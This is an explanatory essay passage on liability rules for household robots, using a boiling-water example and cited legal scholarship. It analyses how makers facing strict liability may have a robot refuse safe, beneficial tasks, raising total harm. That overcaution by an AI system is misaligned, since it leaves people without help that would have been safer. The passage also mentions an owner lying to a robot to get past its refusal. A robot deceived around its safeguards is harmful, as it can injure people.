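According to *Liability for Robots*, makers of aircraft autopilots wrote careful disclaimers and safety warnings, fought claims and rarely settled, and courts generally held the airlines liable instead. But airlines can usually pay, and their pilots have a duty to monitor the autopilot. The owner of a home robot may have neither the money to pay for an injury nor the training to monitor the robot.

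Courts could judge the robot's range of uses by what it does when asked. If it carries a boiling pot on request, then carrying boiling pots is one of its uses, whatever the manual says. An owner who got around a real refusal, for example by telling the robot that the water was cold, would still be negligent.

Another approach is to apply different rules to different tasks. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation should apply depending on the use of AI and the type of harm. A home robot can switch from folding towels to carrying boiling water within a minute, so a court would need the robot's log to know which rule applied. If the robot knocked over the pot while putting the towels away, the parties would dispute which task had caused the burn.

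A maker gives up potential sales when its robot refuses a task, but it may still block too many tasks. In the earlier invented example, owners who carry their own pots cause 500 in harm a year, and a robot doing the same job causes 320. If the maker has to pay for every burn its robot causes, refusing the job saves it 320 but raises total harm by 180. Owners could persuade the maker to allow the job by paying at least 320 more for it, but they have little reason to consider the 500 in harm they would otherwise cause, because they pay for their own spills only when they are careless.

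Negligence partly avoids this problem, since a maker whose robot spills less than people do has a good defence. French law also avoids it, because a host who is the custodian of both the pot and the robot has to pay for the neighbour's burn whoever carries the water. The host therefore has a reason to choose the safer carrier, although home insurance weakens that reason unless insurers charge lower premiums to households that let the robot carry the water.
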